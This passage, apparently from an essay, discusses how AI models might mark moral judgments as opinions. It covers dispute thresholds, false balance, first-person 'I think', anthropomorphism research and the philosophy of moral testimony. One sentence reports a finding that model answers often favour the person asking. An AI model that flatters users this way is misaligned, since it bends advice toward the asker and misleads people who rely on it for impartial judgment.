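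According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the relativist Gilbert Harman argues that telling people what they ought to do implies that they have a motivating reason to do it. They are likely to have one only if they have implicitly agreed with others on how to behave, and Harman assumes that the speaker is a party to the same agreement. Two friends may share such an agreement, but a model has presumably agreed to nothing, so if it says "you should apologise", it assumes an agreement that it isn't part of. It could instead point to the agreement between the friends: "You promised to keep this to yourself, so you should apologise."

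None of these theories requires "in my view" before "slavery was wrong". Ordinary readers don't seem to apply one theory to every issue. In studies that the encyclopedia reviews, people were more likely to think there was only one right answer about robbery than about abortion. They tended to treat an issue as objective if they held their own view strongly and thought that others agreed. Marking only disputed judgments would therefore fit how many people already think about morality, though they could be wrong.

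### Disputed by whom?

One dissenter can't be enough to make a judgment disputed. According to Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, even the most basic moral claims have a few holdouts, as obvious factual claims do. A policy therefore needs a threshold for how many people must disagree. In the Pew survey about partners' phones, 29% of American adults said that looking was sometimes or always acceptable. "It is wrong to look" is therefore disputed if the threshold is a quarter of the public, but not if it is half.

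Whether an unmarked value judgment is a fault also depends on which public's moral views are considered. Arranged marriage and polygamy conflict with views that are common in the United States, but other societies accept them. A model could state that arranged marriage is wrong in one country and mark the same claim as an opinion in another. But it would then be telling each audience what its majority already believes, and it would overlook disagreement within countries. A young woman resisting an arranged marriage may badly need to know that other people in her country object too.

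Opinion polls are also a poor guide to when a value judgment should be marked as opinion. In the United States in 1850, a model that followed public opinion would have added "in my view" to "slavery is wrong", because the claim was bitterly disputed. A poll of voters would have left out nearly everyone who was enslaved.

A better test is whether people still disagree after learning the facts and thinking hard. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) calls the ethics of eating meat controversial because even intelligent, well-informed and thoughtful people disagree about it. Anthropic's rule is similar. The test probably gives a better answer about slavery in 1850, since many of its defenders profited from it and few had listened to enslaved people. But whoever applies the test has to decide whose thinking counts as careful, which is partly a value judgment.

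Developers can at least check that they apply a threshold evenly by testing the opposite claim. If a model labels "abortion is wrong" as an opinion, it should also label "there is nothing wrong with abortion" as an opinion. If it labels only one of them, the developer has taken a side, perhaps unintentionally.

Marking a value judgment as opinion can also create a false balance. "Some people think slavery was wrong" is true, but readers will assume that many people disagree, because otherwise the writer would have said "nearly everyone." Stating what proportion of people hold the view helps if someone has measured it.

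It also helps to say what people disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some apparent moral disagreements are about facts, or about religious beliefs such as whether there is a soul. That probably explains part of the dispute over abortion. In a private quarrel, the disagreement is usually between the two people involved, and it is often about what happened. A condition such as "if she told you in confidence" is then more useful than "in my view".

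### The trouble with "I think"

"I think" is the shortest way to label an opinion. It shows readers that the view is the model's, but it also suggests a person behind the text. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) warns that users may mistake human-like behaviour for real intelligence, emotion or intent, and then trust a system too much or think less critically. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), which surveys ways to make model text less human-like, cites a study in which "I" increased trust in some contexts.

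There is still little evidence of harm. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) uses only real examples of model text that somebody had already described as human-like or harmful, so it can't show how common the harm is. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people before and after they read descriptions of AI systems, and found that human-like wording made no meaningful difference to how they saw the systems. A chatbot calling itself "I" might have more effect than an article that calls it thoughtful.

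Removing "I think" from opinions alone would do little to make a model seem less like a person, because a reply that starts with "I'd be happy to help" gives that impression before it reaches any opinion. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o and found that first-person pronouns were much more common than the other cues that suggested a person.

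Developers could remove all such language. In *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, Miller (2026) wrote seven rules against it and tested them with Claude Sonnet 4 on 30 software tasks. Among other things, the rules forbid the first person, expressions of feeling, implied preferences and most hedges. Human-like markers fell from 1,233 in 390 conversations without the rules to 33 in 390 conversations with them, and first-person words fell from 735 to 1.

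The rule on preferences matters most for value judgments. Under it, the model should state how fast each option is and let the programmer choose, rather than write "It would be better to use a hash map" (a way of storing data). The equivalent for the secret might be "An apology would be awkward. Without one, she may stop confiding in you." That is reasonable advice, but the recommendation now lies in the choice of facts, where readers may be less likely to notice it. For slavery, a neutral list of costs and benefits would be grotesque. Miller's experiment also hardly tested this rule, because the ordinary replies contained only three of the phrases the rule targets, and Miller didn't check whether the restricted replies were as useful.

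A model can make value judgments without saying "I". *Dehumanizing Machines* lists replacing the pronoun with "language models" as one method. "Developers trained this language model to condemn slavery" doesn't suggest that a person is speaking, but it is a factual claim about training, not a condemnation of slavery. For abortion, naming the people who hold a view works better. When giving advice, the model can name the standard, as in "If you want her to trust you again, you should apologise." A user who doesn't care about the friendship can then see that the advice doesn't apply.

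These versions also make sense when someone copies them into an email. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people were right less than 75% of the time when they judged whether a person or a model had written a justification. A reader who sees "I think" in a forwarded message may therefore attribute the view to the wrong author. But "I think" seems harmless when a user has asked for the model's own opinion on something minor, such as which of two titles sounds better.

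### Taking a moral view on a model's word

Readers who recognise a judgment as an opinion still have to decide whether to adopt it. Philosophers discuss this as the problem of moral testimony, or whether to accept a moral view on someone's word. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) calls a verdict without reasons "pure" moral testimony, and a bare "you should apologise" is an example. She argues that people who rely on such verdicts may gain knowledge but usually not understanding, which includes the ability to explain a verdict and judge similar cases. A user who is told to apologise may rightly do so and still not know what to do after the next quarrel.

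Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that answers any moral question. Even if the app were reliable, he thinks people who depended on it would lack something, because their moral beliefs would have little connection to their character. But he considers some kinds of dependence worse than others. It seems harmless to rely on a model for facts, such as how people usually react when a friend reveals a secret. Relying on it to weigh the user's own values, such as loyalty against honesty, is somewhat more troubling. The most troubling case is adopting a new basic value only because it appeared in a model's answer. A user who had no view on abortion and now believes that it is wrong, solely because of a model's answer, may have done this.

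Sliwa thinks that moral testimony is no worse than any other kind. In one of her examples, a couple wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. They ask a friend because their own interests might bias them. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, also points out that people commonly take moral advice.

Sliwa argues that when relying on testimony goes wrong, it is often because the question is controversial. She compares a woman who takes a friend's word that eating meat is wrong with the owner of a painting that may be a Monet. If distinguished experts disagree about the painting, the owner can't settle the question by believing one of them. Likewise, the woman can't settle her question by believing her friend, because another sensible friend might have told her the opposite.

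This is a good argument for marking only disputed judgments, since readers can take the label as a warning that one adviser's word isn't enough. Howell thinks that relying on others is, if anything, worse when nearly everyone agrees, and something is certainly wrong with an adult who has to ask whether torturing people for fun is acceptable. But Sliwa replies convincingly that the ignorance is the disturbing part, and that asking is the best thing such a person can do. Someone who doesn't know that slavery was wrong is better off being told plainly that it was than being told so with "in my view" attached.

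Her defence of advice applies less well to models. The friend's advice is useful to the couple because the friend has no stake in the wedding, but Cheng and colleagues found that models' answers often favour the person asking.

In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore the compromise that other people's moral views can justify revising a moral judgment but never forming one. If this is right, a user who sees nothing wrong in repeating the secret should reconsider on learning that most people would expect an apology. The same fact would give a user with no view no basis for forming one, which is another weakness of only reporting who holds which view.

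A model could also help users reach their own judgment. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare telling a friend that it is raining with pointing out of the window. They want AI moral advisers to do the equivalent of pointing, mainly by asking questions. In the example of the secret, a model might ask what the friend expected when she shared it.

Giving reasons may do less than hoped to make users think for themselves. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked 663 people about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or online for $300. Participants read advice from GPT-4o to choose the selfish option. Without reasons, the advice moved them about 7 points towards that option on a 100-point scale, and adding good reasons made no significant difference.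 Absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient, moved them about 7 points the other way.

Landes, Francis and Everett conclude that people defer to a model's advice as long as it seems good enough. However, the advice "without reasons" still reminded participants that the laptop could sell for $300 online, which is the main reason to break the promise to the uncle. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much reasons matter.
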